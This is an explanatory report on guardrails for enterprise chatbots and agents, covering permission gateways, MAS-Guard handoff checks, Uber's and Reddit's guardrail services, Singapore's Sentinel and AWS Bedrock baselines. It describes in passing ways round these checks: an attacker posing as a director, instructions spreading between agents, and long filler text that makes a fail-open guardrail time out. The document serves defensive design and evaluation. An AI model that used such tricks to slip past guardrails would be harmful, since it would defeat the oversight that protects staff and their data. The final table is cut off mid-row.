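Dantuluri and Sundi found that none of three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limits delegated permissions by default. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They also read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to other software, and judged that it provides only partial protection.

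In the two researchers' own simulation, a hijacked agent with a shared credential could take all 8,100 available actions, while one with a narrowed token could take 1.5 on average. They gave the shared credential access to everything, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. Both researchers also work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of protection. The finding about default settings is more useful, because it means a team building a switchboard with one of these toolkits has to add the limits itself.

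*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries. A chatbot that routes employees' questions to specialised bots usually belongs to the first group, so the company's IT department can require every bot to reject questions that arrive without a user's token.

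### Checking permissions in one place

The company can also check permissions in a central service between the model and the company's other software. *VIVID* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with this design at a state-owned tourism company in China. Staff ask it to analyse resort revenue or process an order, for example, and it chooses among 73 software tools.

The model can propose an action but can't authorise it. Before any tool runs, a gateway looks up the signed-in employee's role and department and compares them with the requested resource and operation. The gateway adds the authorisation details itself, and neither the employee nor the model can see or change them. If the model tries to open an order that the employee isn't allowed to open, the gateway blocks the request, however persuasive the employee's message or a planted instruction is.

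The model made mistakes often enough to need such a check. On 283 test queries, the search put the right tool among its top five in about 89% of cases, the model then picked the right one in 82%, and it filled in the details correctly in 81%. Each percentage covers only the queries that passed the previous step, so the overall success rate is their product, 59%. The first two steps resemble routing, and together they failed on more than a quarter of the queries. With the gateway in place, such a mistake may waste an employee's time or carry out the wrong permitted action, but it shouldn't give her access to someone else's records.

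VIVID used a small model with 8 billion parameters because it had to run on the company's own computers, and a stronger model would probably do better. An earlier version processed 2,375 orders in a three-month deployment at the company, which has more than 1,500 operational staff. Fewer than 1% ended in an error, but employees could watch each step, change the tool or its settings and stop the process, so the error rate measures the software and human checking together.

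Fang and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could get past the gateway, which they list as future work. Role and department are also rather coarse criteria for access. Two managers in the same department may share a role but supervise different people, so a rule based only on these criteria would let each read the other team's appraisals. A company would need a further rule about reporting lines or individual records.

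### Rules for handoffs

Permission checks can't determine whether a question went to the right bot. *MAS-Guard*, by Kachuee, Htut and colleagues at Oracle (2026), proposes guardrails for this part of the system. They combine checks inside each agent with checks on the messages that agents send each other.

The developer writes a charter for each agent, stating its purpose, the kinds of messages it accepts, the subjects it may discuss and the abilities it may use. A central configuration lists which agents may contact which others. In Anna's company, this list could let the front bot, but not the café bot, send questions to the HR bot. The café bot's charter could exclude health information, and a check on the handoff might then catch Anna's misrouted question before it reached the café bot's log.

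Fixed code checks routes and message formats, while a language model checks subjects and meaning. A check that finds a violation can block the message, ask the user to confirm it or send it back with advice. If several checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies. This is a safe default for confidential data, but the HR bot can't use a local rule to permit medical language that a central check blocks. The company would have to write that exception into the central check.

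Kachuee and colleagues tested the system with three current models on six sets of tasks. Without guardrails, 27.1 to 30.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With MAS-Guard, 4.2 to 8.8% succeeded. Success on harmless tasks dropped by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on average. Several competing guardrails also stopped many attacks but disrupted legitimate work much more. One blocked an authorised database result passing between two agents, and the second agent then sent an email saying the data was unavailable.

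The researchers also switched off parts of the system, using one of the three models, to see what each contributed. Checks inside the agents reduced successful attacks the most, from 27.1% to 7.8% on their own. Adding the checks on subjects and meaning lowered the rate to 5.1%, and fixed rules on routes and formats lowered it to 4.8%. However, more than half of the attacks involved a single agent with no handoff, so these averages understate the value of checking handoffs. In a test where malicious instructions spread from one agent to another, the checks inside agents reduced successful attacks only from 24.0% to 23.8%, while adding the checks on subjects and meaning halved the rate to 12.0%.

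In one case, which resembles a departmental bot exceeding its purpose, an agent was preparing a quiz for one student when an attacker, posing as a director, asked for every student's records. The agent's internal checks allowed the request, and so did the fixed rules, because the agent could retrieve records and the message had a permitted format. The check against the agent's charter blocked the request because the task concerned only one student. The same kind of check can also be too strict. In another case, it blocked a document request that contained only authorised information.

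These results may be hard to repeat in an ordinary company. An AI coding agent wrote the test charters using each benchmark's documentation and a separate set of sample cases, so the charters probably suited the attacks better than one written by a busy HR team would. The tests also used deliberate attacks, so a company would have to find out for itself how often the system catches an accidental routing mistake.

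MAS-Guard also relies on the component that passes messages between agents. Kachuee and colleagues assume that this component is trustworthy, and say that their system doesn't replace authentication or access control. It can't fix the problem if the front bot has lost the user's identity. If the checks exceed a time limit that the company can set, the current version lets the message through. This keeps the bots running on a busy day, but messages go through unchecked when the guardrail is slow. For payroll or medical questions, a company would do better to return an error, as Microsoft's document search does when it can't evaluate a user's permissions.

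## Uber's gateway and Reddit's guardrail service

NVIDIA gave its teams common components to build into their chatbots. Uber, the ride-hailing and delivery company, instead put its checks in a gateway between its software and the language models, so that the checks would apply to every team's requests. Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024) describes this gateway, called GenAI Gateway, and the trouble that one of its guardrails caused.

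### One connection to every model

Uber had identified more than 60 uses for language models, in areas such as customer support, process automation and writing content. Teams connected to the models in different ways, which duplicated work and made it hard to monitor costs and vendors. The customer support organisation, for example, already had its own gateway for machine-learning models and extended it to models from OpenAI and Google. It then found it also needed to remove personal data and assign costs, and chose Uber's GenAI Gateway for this.

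Before a team gets access, Uber's security engineers check its planned use against the company's data-handling rules. This review could stop an HR team that plans to send medical notes to an outside vendor, but it wouldn't catch a team that starts sending them six months later unless the change triggers another review.

The gateway accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. A developer writes code as if for OpenAI and changes the model's name to reach a model from Google or one that Uber runs itself. Uber's engineers expected a private format to become outdated quickly, and OpenAI's let teams keep using popular open-source tools. This also helps safety, because teams have little reason to bypass a gateway that is as easy to use as the vendor's service. The gateway checks who is making each request and keeps logs for assigning costs, auditing security and evaluating quality.

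In 2024 close to 30 teams used the gateway, and it handled 16 million queries a month. Uber also mentions about 20 million support summaries a week, more than the gateway's whole traffic, so the figures probably cover different systems or dates. By 2026 more than 800 internal projects used the gateway, and it handled over 100 million requests a day, according to AI Engineer's *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (2026), an account of a conference talk by two Uber engineers. Traffic was then nearly 200 times the 2024 level.

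Software agents probably account for much of the growth. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that agents' weekly requests rose 9.4-fold between February and August. These numbers show that teams use the gateway, but Uber hasn't published comparable counts of the hours the gateway saved or the leaks it prevented.

### What the redactor does to a question

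The gateway's main guardrail in 2024 was a *redactor*, which removes personal data from a request before it goes to an outside vendor. The redactor replaces the first name in a text with ANONYMIZED_NAME_0, the second with ANONYMIZED_NAME_1, and so on, with similar placeholders for phone numbers and other details. It keeps a table of the replacements to put the originals back into the model's answer. At the time, Uber still listed safety and policy guardrails as future work.

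This protects people's data from the vendor but not from other employees. Suppose Anna's bot fetches her colleague Ben's appraisal by mistake. The vendor's model receives the appraisal with ANONYMIZED_NAME_0 in place of Ben's name, but the redactor then restores the name, so Anna reads an appraisal of Ben.

Uber's engineers found that the redactor also made some answers worse. "Who is George Washington?" became "Who is ANONYMIZED_NAME_0?", which no model can answer. An HR bot could have the same problem if an employee asked whether the company's insurance covers Parkinson's disease and the redactor mistook "Parkinson" for a surname.

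Another problem arose with *caching*, which stores the answer to a common question and reuses it when the question comes up again. After redaction, "Who is George Washington?" and "Who is Abraham Lincoln?" become the same text, so the cache can't distinguish them. For example, a manager might ask how many days of leave Ben has left, and then ask the same about Priya. The cache could return Ben's number for both, and the redactor would put Priya's name next to it, so the manager would have no reason to suspect an error.

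Document search becomes less accurate because the placeholders are numbered in the order the names appear. George Washington might be the fifth name in an article about the American Revolutionary War, so the index would list him as ANONYMIZED_NAME_4. In a question that mentions only him, he is ANONYMIZED_NAME_0, which is also the placeholder for the first person named in every other article. The search may then fetch the wrong article.

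Giving each person one permanent placeholder would solve both problems, but Uber considered a company-wide table of names impractical. Such a table would also put all the names the redactor is meant to hide in one place. A company could instead run its cache and document search on its own computers, use the original text for both, and redact only the final prompt. The cache would then contain personal data and need its own access rules.

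The redactor was also slow, especially on long requests. It could add several seconds to a request of a few thousand *tokens* (words or parts of words). This would particularly affect bots that use RAG, because their prompts are long. Uber switched to a model designed for ordinary processors and cut the delay by more than 80% without losing accuracy.

Uber encouraged teams to avoid the remaining problems by using models it ran itself, which didn't need redaction. It also considered dropping the redactor if the vendors' security assurances were good enough. That is reasonable, since a contract that forbids a vendor to keep the data reduces the same risk without making answers worse. However, a contract can't prevent a breach at the vendor, and Uber would have to trust the vendor to honour it. In 2026 Uber still had a redactor, which according to AI Engineer removed more than 20 types of personal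 data.

### AI Guard and a second gateway

Uber later added the missing filters in a central system called AI Guard. The company's abstract for a talk at the 2026 RSA Conference, a security industry event, describes checks for prompt injection, unsafe content, personal data, and violations of policy or approved terminology. The gateway uses five specialised models for safety and policy, and the identity check, redaction and AI Guard together add less than 100 milliseconds, according to AI Engineer. It isn't clear whether that figure applies to a typical request or to nearly all requests, which matters because a service that usually takes 60 milliseconds may occasionally take two seconds.

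False positives accumulate when a request must pass several filters. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from Splunk, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of five filters that each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests. Together they block 41%, because only 0.9⁵, or 59%, get through. Splunk recommends a combined rate below 2%, which would allow each of the five to block only about 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the filters' errors are unrelated. If the filters tend to block the same legitimate requests, the combined rate will be lower.

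Uber's gateway had stopped teams from duplicating work on calls to models, but the problem returned when agents began calling tools. Individual teams built their own connections between the agents and the company's internal systems. Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* reports that this produced hundreds of connections that other teams couldn't reuse, and that nobody could see which data the agents were reading.

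The company responded by adding a second gateway, the MCP Gateway, between the agents and its internal systems. By October 2026, Uber had more than 5,000 tools on it. Software scans the company's thousands of internal services and adds them to the catalogue, but each new tool starts switched off, and the service's owners control which ones agents can use. Without this default, a scan could give agents access to the payroll system without the payroll team's knowledge.

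The MCP Gateway strips personal data from tool results, blocks agents from changing critical services, and applies stricter checks to tools from outside companies. According to *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026), AI Guard works in both gateways. Uber classifies its systems by risk and makes tool policies mandatory for the high-risk ones. A company with departmental bots could likewise set compulsory rules for a payroll bot and allow more freedom for one that handles the café menu.

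Uber also had trouble tracking who had asked for what. An engineer might ask one agent to look into an alarm, and the work might pass through a second agent to a third, which would change some code. The record of the change showed only the third agent. Uber now issues a signed token for each handoff. The token lists the engineer and every agent so far, and expires within minutes.

Mathew and colleagues first considered handling the tokens in a separate gateway between agents. They instead put most of this work into the software kit that teams use to build agents, partly because the information about who started a task originates there. Uber therefore had to start converting agents that teams had built earlier.

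The website The State of AI reports that Uber found attacks can hide in a chain of steps that each look reasonable, which is another weakness of checking single requests. Uber also found that leaks of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were far more common than prompt injection. If that holds for other companies, a simple shared filter for passwords in prompts and logs may prevent more harm than a sophisticated one for injected instructions.

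### When the guardrail service fails

In its abstract for the RSA Conference, Uber promises lessons on how to "avoid failure coupling", in which a bot fails because its guardrail service does. The HR bot sends Anna's question to the service and waits for a verdict. If the service has crashed, Anna gets no answer, even though the bot, its documents and the language model all work.

Each additional service a bot depends on makes this more likely. Suppose the bot, the guardrail service and the model each work 99.9% of the time and fail at different times. The bot would be down for about 9 hours a year from its own failures alone, and for about 26 hours from failures in any of the three.

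If 40 departments share one guardrail service, all their bots also lose the same 9 hours, whereas bots with separate guardrails may each fail on a different day. During a shared outage, Anna can't ask the IT bot what is wrong with the HR bot. But a shared service may fail less often, because spare copies and on-call engineers are easier to justify when many bots depend on it. AI Engineer also points out in a guide to gateways that a gateway concentrates authority, so an intruder who took it over could affect every bot behind it.

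In 2024 Uber's gateway depended on its vendors, and the company was considering using its own models when a vendor was down. Reddit mentions automatic switching of this kind in a 2026 job advertisement for engineers to work on its model gateway. A substitute model needs the same safety tests as the model it replaces.

A company also has to decide what a bot should do when a guardrail doesn't respond. A bot that *fails closed* stops, while one that *fails open* continues without the check. Microsoft's document search fails closed when it can't evaluate a user's permissions. Oracle's MAS-Guard, which checks messages between agents, fails open when its checks take too long.

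Failing closed is the better choice when a mistake is hard to reverse. If the redactor stops working and the gateway fails open, personal data goes to the vendor and can't be recalled. Access checks should fail closed for the same reason. But a filter for rude language on the café bot can fail open, since an hour without it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Refusals can also do harm, for example if an employee who urgently needs the number of the company's crisis line has to wait for a language filter to restart.

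Attackers can also exploit a guardrail that fails open. Uber's early redactor took longer to process longer texts. If a guardrail like that fails open when it reaches a time limit, an attacker could paste in 50 pages of filler to make it run out of time. Refusing texts that are too long to check would prevent this.

During an outage, a bot could compromise between the two by using a simple local filter that recognises bank details and passwords, or by answering only from public documents. The organisation should also test its choice by switching off the guardrail service, because an untested setting may not work as its developers expect.

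### Reddit's scores and policies

Reddit built a more specialised service, which Akiri and Raithel described in December 2025. It checks inputs before they reach a language model and scores them by category, including prompt injection, *jailbreaks* (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), harassment, sexual content and violence. By then, the service was already blocking inputs across Reddit's major products.

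Reddit's use of language models grew quickly in 2024, in its products and its internal tools. The safeguards that came with existing models suited Reddit poorly, because its users write in many different ways and ask many technical questions, which set off false alarms. For example, a programmer may ask how to kill a child process, which means stopping a program that another program started. A filter trained on few programming questions might block the question as violent.

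Reddit's service returns the scores, and a separate policy for each client product determines what happens next. Suppose a comment scores 0.7 for harassment. A tool that summarises abusive discussions for moderators has to accept it, while a shopping assistant can refuse it. Reddit can therefore build and maintain a single detector for products that behave differently. Uber's redactor in 2024 allowed less variation, causing the same problems for a team asking about historical figures as for one handling customers' complaints, unless a team moved to one of Uber's own models.

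Separate policies can also create inconsistency, as when the two departments in the earlier example set different thresholds for the same filter. An update to the shared detector can change the effect of these policies even if nobody edits them. Suppose the HR bot blocks anything that scores above 0.8 for harassment, and a new version of the detector scores most texts slightly higher. An employee's description of bullying that used to score 0.75 now scores 0.85, so the HR bot starts blocking it. The platform team may see only that its detector has improved on average.

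This is why a detector's *calibration* matters, meaning whether its scores match real probabilities. About 80% of the texts that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.8 are harmful, and this stays true after an update. A 2026 Reddit job advertisement lists calibration, accuracy, speed and cost among the qualities that engineers should improve in the company's security models.

Akiri and Raithel report a *99th-percentile latency* below 25 milliseconds, which means that at least 99 of every 100 checks finish within that time. This is more informative than an average, which can hide a few very slow checks. Up to one check in 100 may still take much longer, and a task with more checks is more likely to include a slow one. If an agent needs 30 checks per task and 1% of checks are slow, about a quarter of its tasks will include at least one slow check.

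Departmental bots that take several seconds to answer don't need such a fast guardrail, so an HR team could reasonably accept a slower one if it made fewer mistakes.

### What an F1 of 0.97 hides

Reddit's service also has an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines two measures of a filter. *Precision* is the share of the questions it blocks that really are harmful. *Recall* is the share of the harmful questions that it blocks. The formula is

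F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1. The score is low if either measure is low, so a filter can't score well by blocking everything or almost nothing. But very different filters can have the same F1. Each of the three invented filters below screens 1,000 harmful questions mixed with harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful questions it blocks | Harmful questions it misses | Harmless questions it blocks | F1 |
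|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 942 | 58 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Balanced | 970 | 30 | 30 | 0.97 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 0 | 62 | 0.97 |

The strict filter would suit a bot that can change payroll records, because one successful attack could do far more harm than 62 refusals. The lenient filter is probably better for an HR bot that only explains leave policy, since some of those refusals might go to people asking about a miscarriage or a violent partner. F1 weights both kinds of mistake equally, which few departments would do.

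F1 also leaves out the harmless questions that a filter correctly allows. A test with many harmful questions can therefore make a filter look better than it will be in use, where most questions are harmless. An overall score can also hide a weak category. A filter that scores 0.99 in four categories and 0.89 in a fifth still averages 0.97. The weak category might be prompt injection, where attackers keep changing their wording in response to the filter.

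A department would learn more from separate figures for precision and recall in each category, at the threshold it plans to use. Uber does something similar for another tool, an AI code reviewer. Medisetty lists precision, recall and F1 among the measures for that tool, along with cost, delays, timeouts and noise.

It would learn even more from its own traffic. In a *shadow run*, a guardrail scores real questions without blocking any, so its developers can see what it would have done. Airbnb used shadow runs before it launched an AI customer support assistant, according to the abstract of a talk at QCon San Francisco (2026). Before any customer had received a refusal, the team discovered that one configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. The assistant's safety software later became the basis of a company-wide platform. Each new bot on such a platform would need its own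 shadow run.

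## Singapore's guardrail service for government agencies

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) told parliament that public officers had created more than 20,000 chatbots by November 2025, for tasks such as answering HR questions and explaining procurement rules. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) supplies the software for building these bots. It also runs a separate guardrail service with filters that agencies can adjust, much as Reddit's products each apply their own policy to a shared detector.

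### Four services and what they do

An officer can use AIBots to make a chatbot that answers questions about parental leave, for example. She uploads her agency's documents, writes instructions about tone and limits, and can have a working bot in under 15 minutes, according to GovTech's *AIBots*. GovTech says she then tests it and submits it for approval, after which she can share it across her agency. The platform doesn't accept files classified as confidential.

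Users can also download the files in a bot's collection. This lets them check an answer against its source, but anyone who shares a bot also shares its documents. If an officer uploads a salary spreadsheet by mistake, a filter on the bot's answers won't stop a colleague from downloading it.

Sentinel, the guardrail service, receives a text and a list of filters from an application and returns a score from each filter. In an example from GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), the text "repeat water non-stop" scores 0.98 for jailbreaking, 0.29 for being off-topic and 0 for every kind of offensive content. The application's developers decide how it responds to the scores.

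One of Sentinel's filters compares each question with the bot's system prompt to judge whether it is off-topic. A question about maternity leave can therefore pass in an HR bot but be flagged in a procurement bot, without either team having to list permitted subjects. GovTech trained this filter itself because simpler ones rejected many valid questions, according to its *Overview of Guardrails*.

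Litmus attacks applications before release to test them, and the results help agencies choose guardrails. PlatformAI connects developers who write their own applications to approved commercial language models with Sentinel built in, according to Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* (April 2026).

In December 2024, Sentinel was in closed testing, and GovTech warned agencies not to connect it to live systems. GovTech's *Sentinel* still described it as a proof of concept in May 2025. By November, in *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), GovTech was advising others to test their systems with Litmus and apply Sentinel before launch. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) presents the two as the main parts of a suite called AI Guardian. None of these accounts gives the number of applications that use Sentinel or the share of messages it flags.

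More is known about the use of AIBots. GovTech counted 6,600 bots in late 2024 and 12,000 by February 2025. But officers sent only about a million messages in the seven months to February 2025. That is about 12 a month for each of the 12,000 bots, so many of them were probably experiments that hardly anyone used.

### Which bots must use Sentinel?

Applications that use a model through PlatformAI also get Sentinel, though Thian doesn't say whether an agency can switch the filters off. Other agencies can choose their guardrails. The government's security rules, in GovTech's *Generative AI*, tell each agency to identify the safety risks of its application, set standards for them, test against those standards and add guardrails where necessary. For prompt injection, the rules recommend using the AI system's own detection first. If that isn't good enough, the agency can add a product from AWS,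 Microsoft or GovTech.

The rules therefore require protection, but not the use of Sentinel. GovTech's descriptions of AIBots don't mention Sentinel either, so it is unclear whether the 20,000 bots use its filters.

The rules on where data may go are much stricter. An agency may send confidential data to an outside model only if the model is hosted in Singapore and the vendor is legally bound to keep the data for no more than 24 hours and never train on it. The same restrictions cover outside guardrail services. Otherwise, an agency could leak a confidential message by sending it to a foreign guardrail service for a safety check.

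A central body, the AI Development Group, must review public-facing bots, agents and uses of national importance before deployment. An ordinary internal bot needs approval only from its own agency, which then declares it to the group. Anything built within the approved limits of a "Qualifying Platform" is exempt from these steps, because the rules classify such work as using AI rather than developing it. The rules don't name the qualifying platforms, but AIBots would be an obvious candidate.

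Some exemption of this kind is hard to avoid. A reviewer who spent one hour on each of 20,000 bots would need about ten years. However, a review of the platform can't show whether an officer uploaded the current leave policy, or whether her instructions make the bot refuse questions about miscarriage. MDDI (2026) told parliament in May that AI tools undergo safety and accuracy testing before officers use them, which could be true of AIBots as a platform without being true of every bot on it.

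### A filter for Singlish

Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, an informal English mixed with words from Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. If an officer recommends the canteen's noodles as "die die must try", a filter trained mostly on American English might flag the message as being about suicide. The same filter might miss an insult whose only offensive word is Malay.

GovTech built LionGuard, Sentinel's filter for offensive content, to deal with this. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each message into 3,072 numbers. A small classifier uses these numbers to score the message for hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, violence and misconduct, and to give an overall score for whether it is unsafe.

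Only the classifier needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, so GovTech can retrain it quickly when slang changes. But LionGuard 2 can't work without OpenAI's embedding model, and if OpenAI updates that model, GovTech may have to retrain and retest the filter. The security rules count embedding services as outside services, so the restrictions on confidential data apply to the filter too.

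The researchers trained the classifier on 26,207 texts:

- 20,333 comments from Singaporean online forums
- 2,098 forum comments that a language model had rewritten as questions to a chatbot
- 3,776 texts from public English collections

The team compared six language models with six human annotators and used the three models that agreed best with the annotators to label the texts. It discarded any text on which the three models disagreed. This improved the results, but it probably removed many borderline messages, where the choice of threshold matters most.

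The local comments were far more useful for training than the public English texts. A classifier trained only on the comments reached an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for the English texts alone and 81.5% for both together. Machine-translated training data was a poor substitute for real Tamil. Adding Malay and Tamil translations to the Singlish data lowered F1 on one Tamil test from 50.9% to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translating model lost the offensive meaning of some comments.

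The table compares the F1 scores of LionGuard 2, its predecessor and six other filters on RabakBench, a collection of test messages written for Singapore. The comparison used a threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 66.6% |
| LionGuard 1 | 58.4% | 69.1% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6% | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0% | 7.4% |
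| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2% | 47.3% |

LionGuard 2 also scored 88% in Chinese and 78% in Malay, while no competitor scored above 74% in either. (The paper's tables disagree about which score belongs to which language. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, gives the higher one to Chinese.)

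LionGuard 2 has a large lead in Singlish, but the test somewhat favours it because its developers also created RabakBench, and both use the same definitions of harm. The other filters might also have done better at thresholds chosen for them. On 391 further cases that native speakers helped to write, LionGuard 2 beat its nearest competitor by 8.3 percentage points in Malay but only 2.4 in Chinese. It came first in two of four general English tests.

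Sentinel is weaker in Tamil, so an agency that serves many Tamil speakers might reasonably prefer Google's filter, and making Sentinel compulsory everywhere could leave those people worse protected. The scores also show that, even with the same bot, filter and threshold, an officer who writes in Tamil will get less reliable protection than one who writes in Singlish.

The overall score and the category scores also gave conflicting results on whether a text was unsafe in about 4% of the examples that Tan and colleagues checked. If the HR bot's developers use the overall score and the procurement bot's developers use the category scores, the two bots will sometimes treat the same message differently, even though both teams set their thresholds at 0.5.

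### How many flags are correct?

GovTech advertises Sentinel's adjustable thresholds. To see why agencies might want them, suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A ministry uses it at the same threshold on two bots. Of the messages to the bot that answers complaints from the public, 2% are harmful, compared with only 0.1% for the bot that answers employees' questions about leave.

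| Per 10,000 messages | Complaints bot | Leave bot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 200 | 10 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 98 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 8% |

If *h* is the share of messages that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

0.9*h* ÷ (0.9*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*))

The filter is equally accurate on both bots and wrongly flags about 100 messages on each. It correctly flags 180 harmful messages on the complaints bot, but only nine on the leave bot. Since 11 out of 12 flags on the leave bot are false alarms, anyone who reviews them may soon stop reading them carefully.

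As with F1, a test with many harmful messages can hide this problem. If 13% of the test messages were harmful, as in LionGuard 2's training texts, 93% of the imaginary filter's flags would be correct, and the leave bot's team would discover the problem only after launch.

Suppose the ministry now raises the threshold, so that the filter catches only 60% of harmful messages but wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. Per 10,000 messages, the leave bot misses three more harmful messages and wrongly flags 90 fewer harmless ones, while the complaints bot misses 60 more and wrongly flags 88 fewer. The change is probably worthwhile for the leave bot if the harm is rude language, but it does not seem worthwhile for the complaints bot.

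The example also assumes that the filter wrongly flags harmless messages at the same rate everywhere. In practice, this will happen more often with an HR bot that receives descriptions of bullying than with a bot that receives questions about printer orders, which is another reason the same threshold can cause more problems for the HR bot.

### Who may change a threshold?

These differences are a good reason to let agencies adjust their filters. A child protection agency has to discuss abuse that a tax office's bot would rarely need to mention, and its staff know better than GovTech which refusals would stop their work. The government has moved in this direction with its wider security policy, IM8. Thian reported that GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said at its cybersecurity conference in April 2026 that new controls matched to each system's risk had replaced a "one-size-fits-all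 approach".

Adjustable thresholds can also make protection inconsistent, probably mostly by weakening filters. People complain when a bot blocks a harmless question, but a harmful message that gets through may go unnoticed. Suppose a director can't get an answer about a harassment case, so a developer raises the threshold. If the developer changes jobs and leaves no note, the next team will inherit a weaker filter without knowing that someone chose it.

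GovTech's *Generative AI* rules don't set filter thresholds or specify who may change them. Because each agency sets its own safety standards, its developers can presumably change the thresholds themselves. Agencies must submit any departure from the main safety controls to the AI Development Group, but a looser filter that still meets an agency's own standard wouldn't be a departure. The rules call for new tests after changes to models, system prompts, connected tools and other dependencies. They don't mention threshold changes, although these can alter a bot's behaviour as much as prompt changes can.

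MDDI (2026) reaffirmed in July that the government requires safeguards proportionate to the data's classification and sensitivity. That is a sensible basis for deciding where a model may run, but a poor one for setting a filter against harmful language, because a bot that answers only from public leaflets can still receive a message from a suicidal employee.

Many agencies also have too little traffic to choose a threshold well. If a bot received 12 messages a month and its filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would produce one false positive about every eight months. If 0.1% of its messages were harmful, it would receive one harmful message about every seven years. Its owner would see too few cases to tell whether the threshold was right. GovTech could pool results from similar bots, such as all the HR bots, and recommend a threshold for each kind.

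An agency that wanted something different could then record its reason and the name of the person responsible, as long as it still met any minimum the centre enforced. GovTech already has tools that could help. Thian describes a portal, launched in 2024, that converts written security rules into software-readable form so that agencies can check daily whether their systems comply. The same tools could flag unusual thresholds, but someone would first have to set the limits.

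### One assistant for 150,000 officers

GovTech's next project would give all 150,000 public officers a personal assistant that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In June 2026, some officers were testing the suite, AI Assistant Desk, and GovTech planned a wider release later in the year, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The suite combines approved AI tools, "customisable rules" and a registry that records who owns each agent and what it does. If the registry also recorded each agent's filter settings and who had changed them, that information would be available even when a developer left no note.

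The security layer stays the same when GovTech adds or replaces an outside tool. It could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) mentions a cap on the number of recipients to prevent spam. Fixed rules like these don't depend on a score, so nobody can weaken them by moving a threshold. They still need exceptions, for example for officers who answer citizens' letters by email.

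GovTech also plans automatic checks for offensive language in questions and answers. At this scale, if each officer sent ten messages a day and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 15,000 false positives a day. Many would probably be messages from police officers and social workers who have to quote threats and abuse in their reports.

With departmental bots, GovTech could solve this by giving the social workers' bot a different threshold. A single assistant for everyone would have to adjust its settings to the officer's job or task, so it would need reliable information about both. Goh hasn't said whether GovTech, the agency or the officer will write the customisable rules.

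## How Amazon's cloud combines company-wide and local guardrails

Singapore's government tells its agencies to protect their bots but lets most of them choose their own filters. A company can instead have its cloud provider's software apply a baseline, the minimum set of checks for every bot, even if a department forgets to set it up. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered this feature, called *cross-account safeguards*, since 3 April 2026 in Bedrock, its service for running language models from many developers.

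### Guardrails that developers could leave out

Bedrock guardrails once protected a bot only if its developers attached them to their requests. Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations* points out that anyone with direct access to a model could leave them out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced a partial remedy that let companies reject any request without a particular guardrail. Developers still had to attach it, and if they forgot, their bot stopped working.

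With the 2026 feature, Bedrock adds the guardrail automatically. Sonrai Security tested this by setting up a baseline guardrail against prompt injection, then sending a request that named no guardrail and told the model to forget its instructions and supply a recipe for blueberry pie. Bedrock returned the baseline's refusal in about a third of a second. The test shows that the baseline applied without being named, but one request isn't enough to tell how many attacks it would catch.

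An enforced guardrail can also be empty. Turbot's *Preventive Security for AWS Bedrock* (2026) warns that a guardrail with no content filters lets everything through, yet every request that carries it still technically complies. (Turbot sells software that looks for such gaps.)

### Three levels and fixed versions

Large AWS customers usually divide their software among several *cloud accounts*, each with its own users, settings and bill. A company might give each department one, and run the whole group from a central *management account*. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), guardrails can apply at three levels:

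- Organisation. Central staff choose a guardrail for the whole company or for selected cloud accounts.
- Account. A department's administrators choose a guardrail for every model request from their cloud account.
- Request. Developers attach a guardrail to the requests of a single bot.

Central staff create the company-wide guardrail in the management account and publish a numbered version. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* explains that the policy enforcing the guardrail must specify a numbered version, not a draft. Departments can use that version but can't edit it. To change a filter, central staff publish a new version and update the policy. They can try the new version on a few cloud accounts while the others keep the old one.

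A numbered version locks only the settings. AWS automatically updates the models behind the filters, so version 1 might block a message in June that it allowed in May. Results under Reddit's policies can also change when its detector changes, but Reddit controls when it updates the detector. A Bedrock customer needs to rerun its test questions regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

### A bank with three bots

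Suppose a bank's central staff set a baseline that masks bank account numbers in answers. The HR department's cloud account has a guardrail that blocks medical details. The public bot, which answers customers on the bank's website, adds a guardrail to its own requests to block investment advice. The IT bot's developers add no guardrail of their own.

| Bot | Rule for the whole bank | Rule for its cloud account | Rule for its own requests |
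|---|---|---|---|
| HR bot | Mask bank account numbers | Block medical details | None |
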